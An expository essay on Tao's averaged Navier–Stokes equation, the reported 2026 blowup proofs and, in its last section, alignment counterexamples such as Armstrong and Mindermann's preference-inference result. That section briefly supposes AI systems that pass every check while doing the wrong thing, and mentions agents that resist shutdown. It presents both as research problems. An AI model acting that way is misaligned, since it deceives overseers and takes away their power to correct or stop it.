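The second term is zero. The projection P can be dropped because u is divergence-free and so has zero inner product with every gradient. That leaves the integral of (u·∇)u·u, which equals the integral of u·∇(½|u|²). Integrating by parts again moves the derivative onto u and produces a factor of div u, which is zero. So ⟨B(u,u),u⟩ = 0, which Tao calls the cancellation law. Physically, B moves energy between places and between scales without creating or destroying any.

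Adding up the changes from time 0 to time T gives the energy identity:

½∫|u(T,x)|² dx + ∫₀ᵀ∫|∇u(t,x)|² dx dt = ½∫|u(0,x)|² dx.

Tao describes this identity and its consequences as essentially the only known bound that applies to large initial flows at all later times.

### Supercriticality

The energy identity limits the total energy but does not stop it from gathering in a tiny region. Suppose a flow has about one unit of energy, all in one eddy of width 1/N, where N is the frequency. The eddy's volume is about 1/N³, so its speed v satisfies v²/N³ ≈ 1, and v is about N^(3/2). Since the velocity changes over a distance of 1/N, each derivative multiplies it by about N. The nonlinear term (u·∇)u therefore has size N·v·v = N^(5/2)·v, while the viscosity term, which has two derivatives, has size N²·v.

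At N = 10,000, the nonlinear effect acts at a rate of 10 billion and viscosity at a rate of 100 million, so the ratio is 100. At N = 1,000,000, the ratio is 1,000. The energy bound therefore gives less control at smaller scales, which is why the equation is called supercritical. In two dimensions, an eddy of width 1/N has an area of 1/N², so its speed v is only about N, and both effects have size N²·v. Mathematicians have long known that two-dimensional flows stay smooth.

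The same fact appears in the equation's scaling symmetry. If u(t,x) is a solution, so is λu(λ²t, λx) for any λ > 0. With λ = 100, the new solution is a copy of the flow at one hundredth of the size, with velocities 100 times as high and one hundredth of the energy, and it evolves 10,000 times as quickly. A fluid could therefore produce smaller and smaller copies of the same motion without violating the energy identity.

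Quantities that this rescaling leaves unchanged are more useful. One example is ∫|u|³ dx. Luis Escauriaza, Gregory Seregin and Vladimír Šverák proved in 2003 that a solution cannot blow up while this integral stays bounded. *Mild criticality breaking for the Navier-Stokes equations* (2020) goes further and proves regularity when certain slightly supercritical quantities stay bounded, which partly answers a conjecture of Tao's. These results are conditional because the energy identity doesn't supply the bounds they assume.

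### The averaged operator

Tao replaced B with an operator B̃, an average of many altered copies of B:

B̃(u,v) = average of m₃R₃ B(m₁R₁u, m₂R₂v).

Each R rotates a velocity field, and each m is a Fourier multiplier of order zero. A Fourier multiplier splits a field into waves and multiplies each wave by a number that depends on its frequency and direction. "Order zero" means these numbers stay bounded and change only gradually as the frequency grows, so the multiplier does not amplify finer detail more and more, as a derivative would. An example is a filter that halves every wave running mainly north to south. The rotations and multipliers differ from copy to copy. The version Tao published in the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* also allows copies stretched or shrunk by a limited factor.

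This kind of averaging preserves the usual upper bounds on B. For example, write ‖w‖ₚ for the p-th root of ∫|w|ᵖ dx. One standard estimate is

‖B(u,u)‖₂ ≤ C·‖u‖₆·‖∇u‖₃

for some constant C. Rotating a field changes none of these sizes, and a multiplier of order zero increases them by at most a constant factor. Every altered copy therefore satisfies the same estimate with a larger constant. The average satisfies it too, because the size of an average is at most the average of the sizes. The same reasoning works for nearly all the function spaces that people use for this equation. As Tao, in *Finite time blowup constructions for modifications of the Navier-Stokes and Euler equations*, puts it, the averaged term has equal or lesser "strength" from the point of view of such estimates.

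Averaging does not automatically preserve the cancellation law, so Tao had to choose the copies so that ⟨B̃(u,u),u⟩ = 0 still holds. Apart from this law, the derivation of the energy identity uses only the viscosity term, so the altered equation satisfies the identity exactly. Tao proved that for some B̃ of this kind there is a smooth, rapidly decaying initial velocity from which the solution of

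∂u/∂t = Δu + B̃(u,u)

blows up in finite time.

Without the energy identity, blowup is much easier to produce. For example, if x starts at 1, the equation x′ = x² has the solution 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Tao credits Stephen Montgomery-Smith, Isabelle Gallagher and Marius Paicu, and Dong Li and Yakov Sinai with earlier blowup results for variants of Navier–Stokes that lack the identity. Others had proved blowup for models that have it, but only in five or more dimensions. As far as he knew, his was the first blowup result for an equation of Navier–Stokes type in three dimensions with the energy identity.

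### The model of Katz and Pavlović

To find a suitable B̃, Tao started from a much simpler system by Nets Katz and Nataša Pavlović. *On Discrete Models of the Euler Equation* explains that they divided space into cubes, each made up of eight cubes of half the width, and assigned a number to each cube. If all cubes of the same width have the same number, one number per scale is enough. Palasek (2026), in *Finite-time blow-up in an elementary model of the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, writes this model in a form that becomes, for scales that halve each time in three dimensions,

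Xₖ′ = −4ᵏXₖ + 2^(5(k−1)/2)·Xₖ₋₁² − 2^(5k/2)·XₖXₖ₊₁.

Xₖ² measures the energy at frequency N = 2ᵏ. The first term is viscosity, which acts at rate N². The second is a gain from the next larger scale and the third is a loss to the next smaller one, both with the factor N^(5/2) that the energy bound allows. Multiplying the equation by Xₖ gives the change in energy at scale k. The nonlinear loss at scale k is 2^(5k/2)·Xₖ²Xₖ₊₁, which equals the gain at scale k + 1, so the model has its own energy identity.

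Alexander Kiselev and Andrej Zlatoš proved that, without viscosity, the model blows up from any nonzero initial state. *Dyadic models for fluid equations* (2022) describes similar results for related models with weak enough viscosity. The model itself, however, stays smooth when it has the viscosity of the three-dimensional equation.

This happens because energy spreads across scales. Scale k + 1 starts passing energy to scale k + 2 as soon as it receives a little, long before scale k is empty. The energy soon forms a cascade in which about the same amount flows through every scale per second. For the flow 2^(5k/2)·Xₖ²Xₖ₊₁ to be the same at every k, Xₖ must shrink like N^(−5/6). Each scale then passes on its energy at a rate 2^(5k/2)·Xₖ of only about N^(5/3), which is less than viscosity's rate of N². At N = 10,000, these rates are about 4.6 million and 100 million, so viscosity dissipates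 the energy before it reaches arbitrarily small scales.

The same calculation explains the results in higher dimensions. In d dimensions, an eddy with one unit of energy has speed N^(d/2), so the nonlinear factor is N^((d+2)/2) and the cascade's rate is N^((d+2)/3). In four dimensions this rate equals the viscous rate, N². In five it is N^(7/3), which is faster than the viscous rate. Katz and Pavlović, and later Alexey Cheskidov, proved blowup for models of this kind in five and higher dimensions.

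### A delayed transfer

In three dimensions, then, the energy has to stay together. Tao needed a system in which nearly all the energy waits at one scale, then moves to the next scale at once. He built it from three kinds of coupling, which he called gates:

| Gate | Equations | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | x′ = −xy, y′ = x² | Moves energy from x to y |
| Amplifier | x′ = −y², y′ = xy | Makes y grow exponentially, at a rate set by x |
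| Rotor | x′ = −yz, y′ = xz, z′ = 0 | Exchanges energy between x and y, at a speed set by z |

Each gate leaves x² + y² + z² unchanged (x² + y² for the first two gates), so any circuit of them conserves energy. Katz and Pavlović's model uses only pumps. Palasek traces the amplifier to a model that the physicist Alexander Obukhov published in 1971.

Tao's circuit has four numbers at each scale, a, b, c and d. Nearly all of the energy starts in a, and it moves to the next scale as follows:

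1. A weak pump moves a little energy from a to b. Since a hardly changes, b grows steadily and works as a clock.
2. The clock b drives an amplifier that makes c grow. An extremely weak pump from a supplies the tiny amount that c starts with.
3. The value of c sets the speed of a rotor between a and d. While c is negligible, almost nothing happens. Once c is large enough, the rotor quickly starts moving energy from a to d.
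4. A strong pump moves the energy from d to the number a of the next scale.

A simplified calculation shows why the third step is so abrupt. If a stays at 1, b = εt for some small ε, and the amplifier has strength M/ε, then c′ = Mtc, which gives c = c₀·e^(Mt²/2), where c₀ is the starting value. If c₀ is e^(−M) times the level at which the rotor becomes noticeable, c reaches that level at t = √2, or about 1.41. With M = 100, c is less than a trillionth of that level at t = 1.2, but it grows by a factor of more than 1,200 between t = 1.40 and t = 1.45. Increasing M can make the change arbitrarily sudden while keeping it at t = √2.

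The clock at the next scale depends on that scale's own a, so it starts only when the energy arrives. This prevents the early leakage that creates a cascade in the Katz–Pavlović model.

If each scale is half the width of the last, each stage is 2^(5/2), or about 5.7, times as fast as the one before. If the first stage takes one second, all the stages together take about 1.21 seconds. The stage at frequency N lasts about N^(−5/2), during which viscosity removes a fraction of the energy of order N²·N^(−5/2) = N^(−1/2). This is about 1% at N = 10,000, and the later stages bring the total to only about 3.4%. Most of the energy therefore reaches every scale in turn, and the fluid's speed, about N^(3/2), grows without limit.

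### From the circuit back to a fluid

The circuit is a system of equations for a list of numbers, so Tao had to turn it into an equation for a velocity field. He gave each of the four numbers a small divergence-free flow pattern, made from waves in a narrow range of frequencies. The next scale uses shrunken copies of the same four patterns. The fluid's velocity is approximately the sum of all the patterns, each multiplied by its number in the circuit.

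A gate now becomes an operator on velocity fields. For example, a pump from a to b contains an operator that measures the amount of pattern a, squares it, and adds that much of pattern b. Tao showed that each such operator is an average of altered copies of B. Fourier multipliers can restrict B to the interaction of waves near three chosen frequencies, and rotations can turn those waves to the required directions. Since B has some effect on suitably chosen waves, the right combination of copies produces a coupling with the required strength and sign.

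Viscosity fits the circuit less exactly, because it damps the waves within one pattern at slightly different rates and so distorts the pattern. Tao had to prove that the resulting errors stay too small to disturb the timing of the transfers.

### Which proofs the theorem excludes

A proof of regularity must fail if it uses only the following:

- the smoothing effect of the viscosity term Δu, which Tao left unchanged;
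- the cancellation law, and with it the energy identity;
- upper bounds on B(u,v) in terms of u and v that remain true for B̃.

If such a proof were correct, it would also show that the averaged equation never blows up. The exclusion applies however long or ingenious the argument is. It covers the most obvious strategy, which is to control the solution for a short time with estimates on B, use the energy bound to continue for another short time, and repeat indefinitely. Many weaker results can still be proved this way. For example, the standard proofs that sufficiently small initial flows stay smooth also work for the averaged equation.

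The same facts can't prove blowup either. Averaging B with −B gives B̃ = 0, which satisfies the cancellation law and every upper bound that B does. The equation then becomes the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = Δu, whose solutions always stay smooth. Tao's example and the heat equation form a pair of countermodels, like the two oracles for P versus NP, although the heat equation is a trivial example to find.

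A successful proof can still use any property of B that averaging destroys. The best-known candidates involve the vorticity ω = curl u, which measures how fast and in which direction the fluid spins at each point. For the true equation it satisfies

∂ω/∂t + (u·∇)ω = Δω + (ω·∇)u.

The left side describes the fluid carrying its vorticity along, and the last term describes the fluid stretching and turning it. In two dimensions the last term is zero, so the largest value of the vorticity cannot increase. This gives a proof of regularity that makes little use of the energy identity. In three dimensions stretching can strengthen the vorticity, but the equation still contains much more information than an upper bound on B. The averaged equation has no such law in general, because the velocity that would carry the vorticity comes from a mixture of rotated and filtered flows.

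Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák used this equation in their theorem about ∫|u|³ dx, so Tao's example does not apply to their method. Tao later showed that related properties can also be insufficient to rule out blowup. He modified the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, in a way that still conserves circulation but allows blowup.

### Whether the equation is too artificial

No real fluid obeys the averaged equation. Tao chose its nonlinear term to make one particular solution blow up, so someone might object that we can learn nothing about water from it. Palasek calls the averaged equation's interactions "highly artificial" and notes that many have no clear counterpart in the true equation.

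The objection doesn't affect the barrier. The fractions are not the real numbers, but they satisfy the ordered-field axioms and contain no square root of 2, so those axioms can't prove that 2 has one. Similarly, a proof that uses only the properties shared by B and B̃ applies to both, however strange B̃ is. Anyone who thinks a proof avoids the barrier because the true equation is more natural must identify the step that uses that difference.

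The objection is stronger against a prediction that real fluids blow up. Tao wrote in 2014 that he was increasingly inclined to believe in blowup for the true equation, though only from a very small set of initial flows. The theorem gives some support to this view, because it shows that the energy identity does not prevent a fluid-like system from concentrating its energy. But it doesn't show that the true B can produce the required sequence of transfers, which the additional structure in the vorticity equation might prevent.

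Palasek criticizes the second use. He describes Tao's work as the first step of a strategy to find a simplified model that blows up and then reproduce its behavior in the true equation. He considers the second step "hopelessly far out of reach" for Tao's circuit. One reason is that the circuit's pumps work only between scales of similar size, so it is hard to keep neighboring scales from disturbing each other.

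His alternative uses only Obukhov's kind of coupling, in which each scale makes the next smaller one grow exponentially. The true equation contains interactions of this kind. The frequencies grow faster than in a geometric sequence, for example 10, 10^1.2, 10^1.44, with each exponent 1.2 times the last. The gaps between scales therefore widen, which gives each scale time to grow while the next larger one stays almost constant. Palasek proved that this model blows up in three dimensions with viscosity and a smooth outside force. The force cancels the viscosity at each scale until it is that scale's turn to grow, and it fades to zero as the blowup approaches. Sam Looi showed that the model can't blow up without such a force.

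### A machine made of fluid

Tao also proposed a way to carry out the second step. His circuit passes its energy to a smaller circuit of the same design, which passes it to a still smaller one. He compared this to a von Neumann machine, which builds copies of itself. Quanta Magazine's *A Fluid New Path in Grand Math Challenge* (2014) recounts how he began to think like an electrical engineer, in terms of capacitors, resistors and fuses, and then realized he was trying to make a computer out of fluid. He could choose B̃ in the averaged equation to supply whatever gates he needed, but in the true equation the fluid's own motion would have to supply them.

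The proposal is to find flow patterns in a fluid without viscosity that work as logic gates, with one pattern changing how others interact, and to combine them into a machine that can follow a program. The program would have the machine build a half-sized copy of itself, transfer most of its energy to the copy, and shut down without leaving behind currents that would disturb the copy. If every copy does the same, the fluid reaches ever smaller scales and higher speeds in a finite time.

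Supercriticality makes it reasonable to start without viscosity. If each copy of the machine keeps enough of the energy, viscosity is only a small disturbance, and it matters less with each generation. The scaling symmetry sets the threshold at half. An exact half-sized copy of a flow moves twice as fast, has half the energy, and is affected equally by viscosity. So if each machine passes on more than half of its energy to a half-sized copy, the copy moves more than twice as fast and viscosity affects it less. The machine can therefore lose almost half of its energy in each generation, but it can't lose more than half every time.

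The other requirements are harder. Such a machine has no solid walls or wires to hold its parts in place, and every part exerts pressure on every other part, however far away. It also has to tolerate errors, because a small fault in one generation would otherwise grow in the next. Tao wrote in a blog post, quoted in ScienceBlogs' *Explodierende Flüssigkeiten* (2014), that there was a "real (but remote) possibility" of adapting his construction to the true equation. He told Quanta that he knew of no immediate mathematical objection.

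Nobody had built such a machine by May 2026, when Palasek wrote that the regularity question still seemed far from an answer. OpenAI announced a proof of blowup on 8 September that year. *Sharp Regularity Thresholds for Viscous Katz–Pavlović Dyadic Models* (2026) cites that proof.

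## From the averaged equation to the blowup proofs, 2014–2026

Tao's averaged equation ruled out regularity proofs that use only the energy identity and general upper bounds. Other strategies remained, such as following the vorticity or limiting where a singularity could form. In 2016 and 2023, Tao and Matei Coiculescu found countermodels for parts of these strategies too. In autumn 2026, mathematicians and AI companies announced proofs that solutions of the true equations can blow up, first with an outside force acting on the fluid and then without one. If the last proof is right, the excluded arguments were all attempts to prove something false.

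### Changing how vorticity produces velocity

For the Euler equations, which have no viscosity, blowup means that the vorticity becomes unbounded. The vorticity equation is the Navier–Stokes one without the smoothing term Δω. A second equation, u = curl(Aω), gives the velocity u at each moment from the vorticity ω. In the original Euler equations, A is the inverse of −Δ, so it divides a wave of frequency N by N². In *Finite time blowup for Lagrangian modifications of the three-dimensional Euler equation*, Tao (2016) kept the vorticity equation and replaced A with other operators that shrink waves by a similar factor.

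Much of the structure of a real fluid survives this change. The total vorticity passing through a surface that moves with the fluid stays constant, which is Kelvin's circulation theorem. The fluid still carries its vortex lines, the curves that follow the direction of the vorticity. It also conserves helicity, a measure of how those lines twist around each other. If A is self-adjoint (a symmetry condition), there is a conserved energy too.

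Tao proved blowup for three choices of A. The first is designed to squeeze the vortex lines through a neck whose radius shrinks like √(1 − t). By Kelvin's theorem, the vorticity in the neck grows as the neck's cross-sectional area shrinks. At t = 0.99 the radius is a tenth of its original value, so the area is a hundredth and the vorticity is 100 times as strong. At t = 1 the vorticity becomes infinite, unless the flow has already broken down in some other way. This version has no conserved energy. The other two conserve an energy that can be arbitrarily close to the kinetic energy of a real fluid with the same vorticity.

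A regularity proof for the Euler equations therefore can't rely only on circulation, energy and estimates on A, and must use some more specific property of the true A. This barrier rules out arguments that the averaged equation did not, but only for fluids without viscosity. Few experts believed in regularity for the Euler equations even before this result; Tao noted that blowup was already "widely expected".

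### Limiting the size of the singular set

Another strategy, called partial regularity, was to prove that singularities can form only on a very small set, then to keep lowering the bound on its dimension. In 1982 Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg proved that the singular points of a Navier–Stokes flow, as a set in space and time, are too few to fill a curve. Nobody has improved their bound on the dimension, and Vladimir Scheffer showed that their method can't improve it. He constructed flows that satisfy only an inequality version of the equations and are singular on sets of any dimension below one.

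Coiculescu (2023), in *Partial Regularity and Blowup for an Averaged Three-Dimensional Navier-Stokes Equation*, constructed a countermodel for the strategy as a whole. He replaced the viscosity term Δu with −(−Δ)^α u, which damps waves of frequency N at the rate N^(2α). The energy bound allows nonlinear effects to act at the rate N^(5/2), so damping keeps up when α is at least 5/4. Mathematicians already knew that smooth flows stay smooth in that range, but the question was open for α below 5/4.

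Coiculescu proved two things for every α between 1 and 5/4:

- For a large class of nonlinear terms, including the true one, the singular points at the moment of first blowup form a set of dimension at most 5 − 4α. With α = 1.1 this is 0.6, while a curve has dimension 1.
- The class also contains an averaged term, built with Tao's circuit, for which a smooth flow does blow up.

The properties that define the class therefore guarantee that the singular set is small, but not that it is empty. Coiculescu concluded that refining partial regularity would not prove regularity without using more of the true equation's structure. His theorem does not cover ordinary viscosity, α = 1, because a step in the proof that the singular set is small fails there. The averaged equation still blows up at α = 1.

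### Forced and unforced flows

The equation for a forced flow has an extra term f on its right-hand side, which represents an outside push at each point and time. Any velocity field solves this equation for some f, because one can define f as the amount by which the other terms fail to balance. For example, x = 1/(1 − t) solves x′ = −x + f if f is 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t), but then f becomes infinite along with x. Forced blowup is interesting only if f stays smooth through the time of blowup, because then the fluid's own motion has to produce the infinite speed.

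The Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem, written by Charles Fefferman, allows a force. It lists four alternatives and offers the prize for proving any one of them. Alternative A states that every smooth unforced flow in all of space stays smooth, and B states the same for a periodic box. C and D state that some smooth starting flow, with some smooth force, has no smooth solution for all time. Forced blowup can therefore prove C and D while leaving A and B open. Scientific American reported that most experts left the force out because they assumed it made no difference. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that a force might make blowup easier to prove.

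These are the main results of 2026:

| Date | Equation | Force | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Porous medium, Boussinesq, Euler | Smooth | Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI |
| By 8 September | Euler | None | OpenAI |
| 20 November | Euler | None | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes | None | Alpöge and Buckmaster |

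### Adding waves to a forced flow

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa built their solutions in stages. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, describes the general scheme:

1. Start with a smooth flow and the force that it needs.
2. Add a small wave of much higher frequency, placed so that the existing flow amplifies it shortly before the blowup time. The combined flow must nearly satisfy the equation, so that the extra force is tiny.
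3. Treat the result as the new starting flow and repeat, with a higher frequency and less time remaining.

A wave can be small and still steep. For example, 0.01·sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01 in size, but its slope reaches 10. The waves can therefore make the flow's gradients grow without limit. Keeping the force smooth is the difficult part, because each derivative multiplies a wave of frequency k by about k. The extra forces therefore have to shrink faster than every power of 1/k as k grows.

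Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved blowup for the Euler equations with a force that has one continuous derivative but not two. They had already proved it with a smooth force for the porous medium equation, which describes fluid seeping through a material such as sand. Alpöge and Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, found a variant that gives a smooth force for all three equations in the table. One of these, the Boussinesq equation, describes a two-dimensional fluid that rises or sinks because of differences in density.

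The two relied heavily on AI models and had the proofs formalized in Lean. Tao noted that they had to release the papers before they finished rewriting them. He also thought the method was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

### OpenAI's forced Navier–Stokes flow

OpenAI announced such a result the next day. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Buckmaster has questioned how much the company drew on his and Alpöge's work, and that OpenAI has denied any wrongdoing.

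OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* considers a fluid of any positive viscosity that starts at rest. A smooth force, confined to a bounded region and a limited time, sets the fluid moving. Its velocity becomes unbounded at time 1, although its total energy stays bounded. The paper claims alternatives C and D.

The flow is a shrinking vortex. Fluid spirals in towards a vertical axis and leaves along it, both up and down. The fluid spins faster as it moves inwards, like a skater pulling in their arms, while viscosity carries some of the spin back out. If τ is the time left before blowup, the core has a radius of about τ^(1/2) and a speed of about τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. With h = 0.005 and all hidden constants set to 1, the core at τ = 10⁻⁶ has a radius of 0.001, a speed of about 1,070 and an energy of only 0.0012.

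By itself, this vortex would need an infinite force, because the equations don't balance in a ring around the core, where the vortex joins the calmer fluid outside, and the imbalance grows without limit. OpenAI's construction corrects the imbalance with two families of waves in that ring. An exponentially small force starts each wave, and the difference in speed between neighboring layers of fluid then amplifies it.

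A wave carries net momentum even though its velocity averages to zero. If fluid moving outwards spins slightly faster than average and fluid moving inwards spins slightly slower, both motions transfer spin outwards. The construction uses waves whose transfers cancel the infinite part of the imbalance. Further corrections leave a smooth remainder, which is the force.

OpenAI states that its agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agent started, and that its model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that this Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, and more generally that no algorithm can reliably translate ambiguous mathematical prose into a formal language.

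If Hansen is right about this case, the Lean check isn't evidence for the paper's argument. The theorem could still hold, because any complete Lean proof proves it if the final statement matches Fefferman's alternatives.

On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) stated that the problem "has apparently been settled". It didn't mention OpenAI or the question of the force, and it called the institute's evaluation process "deliberately unhurried". Faisal explains that the prize rules require publication and two years of general acceptance before an award. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

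### Euler blowup without a force

A force can start each wave when the construction needs it, but without a force the starting flow must already contain every wave. Each wave must begin small enough for the whole flow to be smooth, persist through the earlier stages, and then grow at the right time.

For the Euler equations, earlier proofs had avoided part of this difficulty. Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou proved blowup for a smooth flow inside a cylinder with a solid wall. Other proofs used starting flows of limited smoothness. *Incompressible Euler Blowup at the C^(1,1/3) Threshold* (Shkoller, 2026) is the most recent of these. C^(1,1/3) smoothness guarantees only that moving two points 1,000 times closer together brings their velocity gradients about 10 times closer.

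OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for the Euler equation* claims blowup from a smooth starting flow in open space. The construction again adds waves in stages. At each stage, the gradient of the current flow amplifies a new wave until the wave's own gradient is large enough to amplify the next one. The proof specifies the form each wave should have at its stage, then solves for a small disturbance at time zero that produces it. The disturbances are so small that their sum is smooth, but the gradients at the center grow without limit.

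Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu released a proof of the same result on 20 November. Tao ranked it as the best digested of that day's three announcements because it is written for human readers and also formalized in Lean. The Euler blowup result is probably correct, since it has two proofs and one of them is both readable and formalized.

### The unforced Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes paper of 20 November is less settled. It claims that smooth flows can blow up with no external force, both in open space and in a periodic box, which would make alternatives A and B false. Its method, unlike that of the September proofs, is to find an approximate discretely self-similar solution by computer and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. Tao describes this as one of the expected routes.

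A discretely self-similar flow repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. If each repetition is half the size of the last, for example, it moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. If the first takes one second, all of them together take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, and the speed grows without bound as that time approaches.

A computer can only approximate such a flow, but mathematicians can still use an approximation to prove that an exact solution exists. For example, the square of 1.4142 is slightly below 2 and the square of 1.4143 is slightly above, so the exact square root of 2 lies between them. The corresponding argument for a fluid needs rigorous bounds on how far the approximate flow is from satisfying the equation and on how errors grow. Programs compute these bounds with interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for every number to account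 for rounding errors.

That part of the evidence is missing. Faisal reports that the Lean code, about 600,000 lines, assumes that a suitable approximate flow exists. The authors did not release the file that contains this flow, which they call the certificate. They published only its cryptographic hash, which will later let people confirm that nobody has changed the file, but not that it works. The interval-arithmetic check is unpublished too. So people can use Lean to check only a conditional statement, that the fluid blows up if a flow with the stated properties exists.

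Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported on 22 November that nobody outside the team had checked the claim. A few days later, the newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* still described the certificate as unreleased. Until the certificate is released, the result depends mainly on trusting the authors about one calculation. That calculation could fail, but the plan is well understood and the authors have committed to a particular file.

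### Tao's barrier after the proofs

If the certificate holds up, regularity is false, so every strategy for proving it was bound to fail, including those Tao's barrier ruled out. The barrier was still useful because it showed twelve years earlier, when nobody knew the answer, that the most obvious strategy would fail. Tao wrote then that a proof of regularity would need "finer structure" in the nonlinear term, but it now seems that no finer structure would have been enough.

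If the proof for OpenAI's forced flow is sound, that flow is a better countermodel than the averaged equation, even if the unforced proof fails. It has the true nonlinear term, so it keeps every property of B that averaging destroys. A smooth force can add only a limited amount of energy in a finite time, so arguments based on energy usually still work when one is added. Any regularity proof for unforced fluids that still worked with a smooth force added would contradict OpenAI's theorem, so a valid proof would have to depend on the absence of a force.

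The outcome also agrees with Coiculescu's conclusion about partial regularity. In OpenAI's flow, the singularity forms at a single point in space and time. The 1982 theorem allows this, and so would a sharper bound on the dimension of the singular set, since a point has dimension zero.

None of the proofs builds the fluid computer that Tao proposed. His circuit was meant to pass nearly all its energy to ever smaller scales faster than viscosity could dissipate it. With one unit of energy in a region of width 0.001, the speed would be about 31,600. OpenAI's vortex reaches only about 1,070 at that width in the example above, and viscosity affects its inward flow right up to the blowup. Viscosity also remains important at ever smaller scales in a discretely self-similar flow, which is the limiting case of Tao's self-copying machine. But a computer search finds a flow that repeats on its own,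 without anyone having to design logic gates.

The waves in the September proof are closer to the amplifier in Tao's circuit, and even closer to Palasek's May 2026 model, which uses only amplifiers and a smooth force. But the method came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work on the fluid equations themselves, and OpenAI's paper mentions the averaged equation in only one sentence of its historical introduction.

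This suggests that the averaged equation was only weak evidence for blowup. Tao could choose its nonlinear term from an enormous family, so an example that blows up would probably have existed whether or not real fluids do. Coiculescu cited it as evidence for the narrower claim that a type of proof was certain to fail. By September 2026, Tao could write that experts widely expected blowup both with and without a force, but they had better reasons by then, including the results of Chen and Hou and of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. This countermodel happened to agree with the truth about the original problem, unlike the Davenport–Heilbronn function and Fortnow and Sipser's oracle.

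## Alignment proposals ruled out by counterexample, 2015–2026

Some alignment researchers use arguments similar to the barrier results for P versus NP, though their field has no theorems as well studied. One person proposes a method, and another describes a system that passes all of the method's checks and still does the wrong thing. The closest matches to a barrier result concern three problems: learning what people value by watching them, building agents that let people switch them off, and getting a model to report facts that its trainers can't see. These problems are most serious when people can no longer reliably judge a system's work.

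### Inferring values from behavior

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behavior that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's behavior and searches for the reward function that explains it. Most inverse methods assume that people choose the best action available, or that they choose better actions more often and make random mistakes. But many human mistakes are systematic. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for goods.

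Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what an observer can learn about people's preferences without assuming how rational they are. They described a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's skills and biases. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. To make the task as easy as possible, they assumed the observer already knows the whole policy.

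Suppose that a person has only one choice to make, between tea and coffee, and always takes tea. Here are three compatible pairs:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the drink with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the drink with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |

A machine built to serve this person should bring tea if the first row is right and coffee if the last row is right. More observation doesn't help, because every row predicts tea every time. The indifferent planner produces the same behavior whatever the rewards are, and a planner like it can be constructed for any policy. So for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The countermodel is a person who behaves identically but wants something else.

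Choosing at random doesn't solve the machine's problem either. If rewards range from −1 to 1, bringing the wrong drink can leave the person 2 worse off than bringing the right one. Flipping a coin gives an average loss of 1 if the person strongly prefers either drink, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that the worst-case loss is always at least half of the largest possible loss.

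### Why simplicity does not help

Many machine learning theorems show that nothing can be learned if every hypothesis is equally likely. The usual reply is to give simpler hypotheses more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't solve the problem of inferring an agent's preferences from its behavior. Each hypothesis in that problem pairs a reward function with a planner that turns it into behavior. They measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

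Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy has a million bits. Every compatible pair needs at least about a million bits, because running its planner on its reward function reproduces the policy. But a little extra code turns the policy into each kind of pair in the table. The indifferent planner, for example, is the policy plus an instruction to ignore the rewards. If converting between the policy and a pair takes at most 100 bits in either direction, all three pairs are within about 200 bits of the shortest compatible pair.

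Another pair produces the same behavior as the true pair of planner and rewards. In this pair, every reward has the opposite sign, and the planner reverses the signs back before it uses them. The program is only slightly longer, but the values are the opposite of the person's.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved both results for any programming language in which operations like these are short. They also argued, but did not prove, that the pair people would accept as correct is much more complex than the pairs in the table. The correct pair has to specify the size of every bias and account for why irrelevant numbers seem to affect the price of chocolate more than the price of wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may give different answers at different times, so the correct pair seems to contain information that the policy lacks.

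The barrier holds even if this last claim is false, because of the mirror image. Under the usual weighting, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so a ten-bit gap between a hypothesis and its mirror image would favor the shorter one by a factor of 1,024. But a gap that small can depend on the choice of programming language, which has nothing to do with what the person wants. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

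### Assumptions about people

Inferring what people want from their behavior requires information that the behavior doesn't contain, much as proving that √2 exists requires adding completeness to the ordered field axioms. Armstrong and Mindermann call this information normative assumptions. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

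Knowing how a person reaches decisions could also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong poker hand and stays in against Bob. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If she calculated from the cards that she would probably win, she wanted the money, but if she judged from Bob's confidence that she would probably lose, she wanted to flatter him. Her brain works differently in the two cases, but an observer would have to know what its parts represent to tell which one it was.

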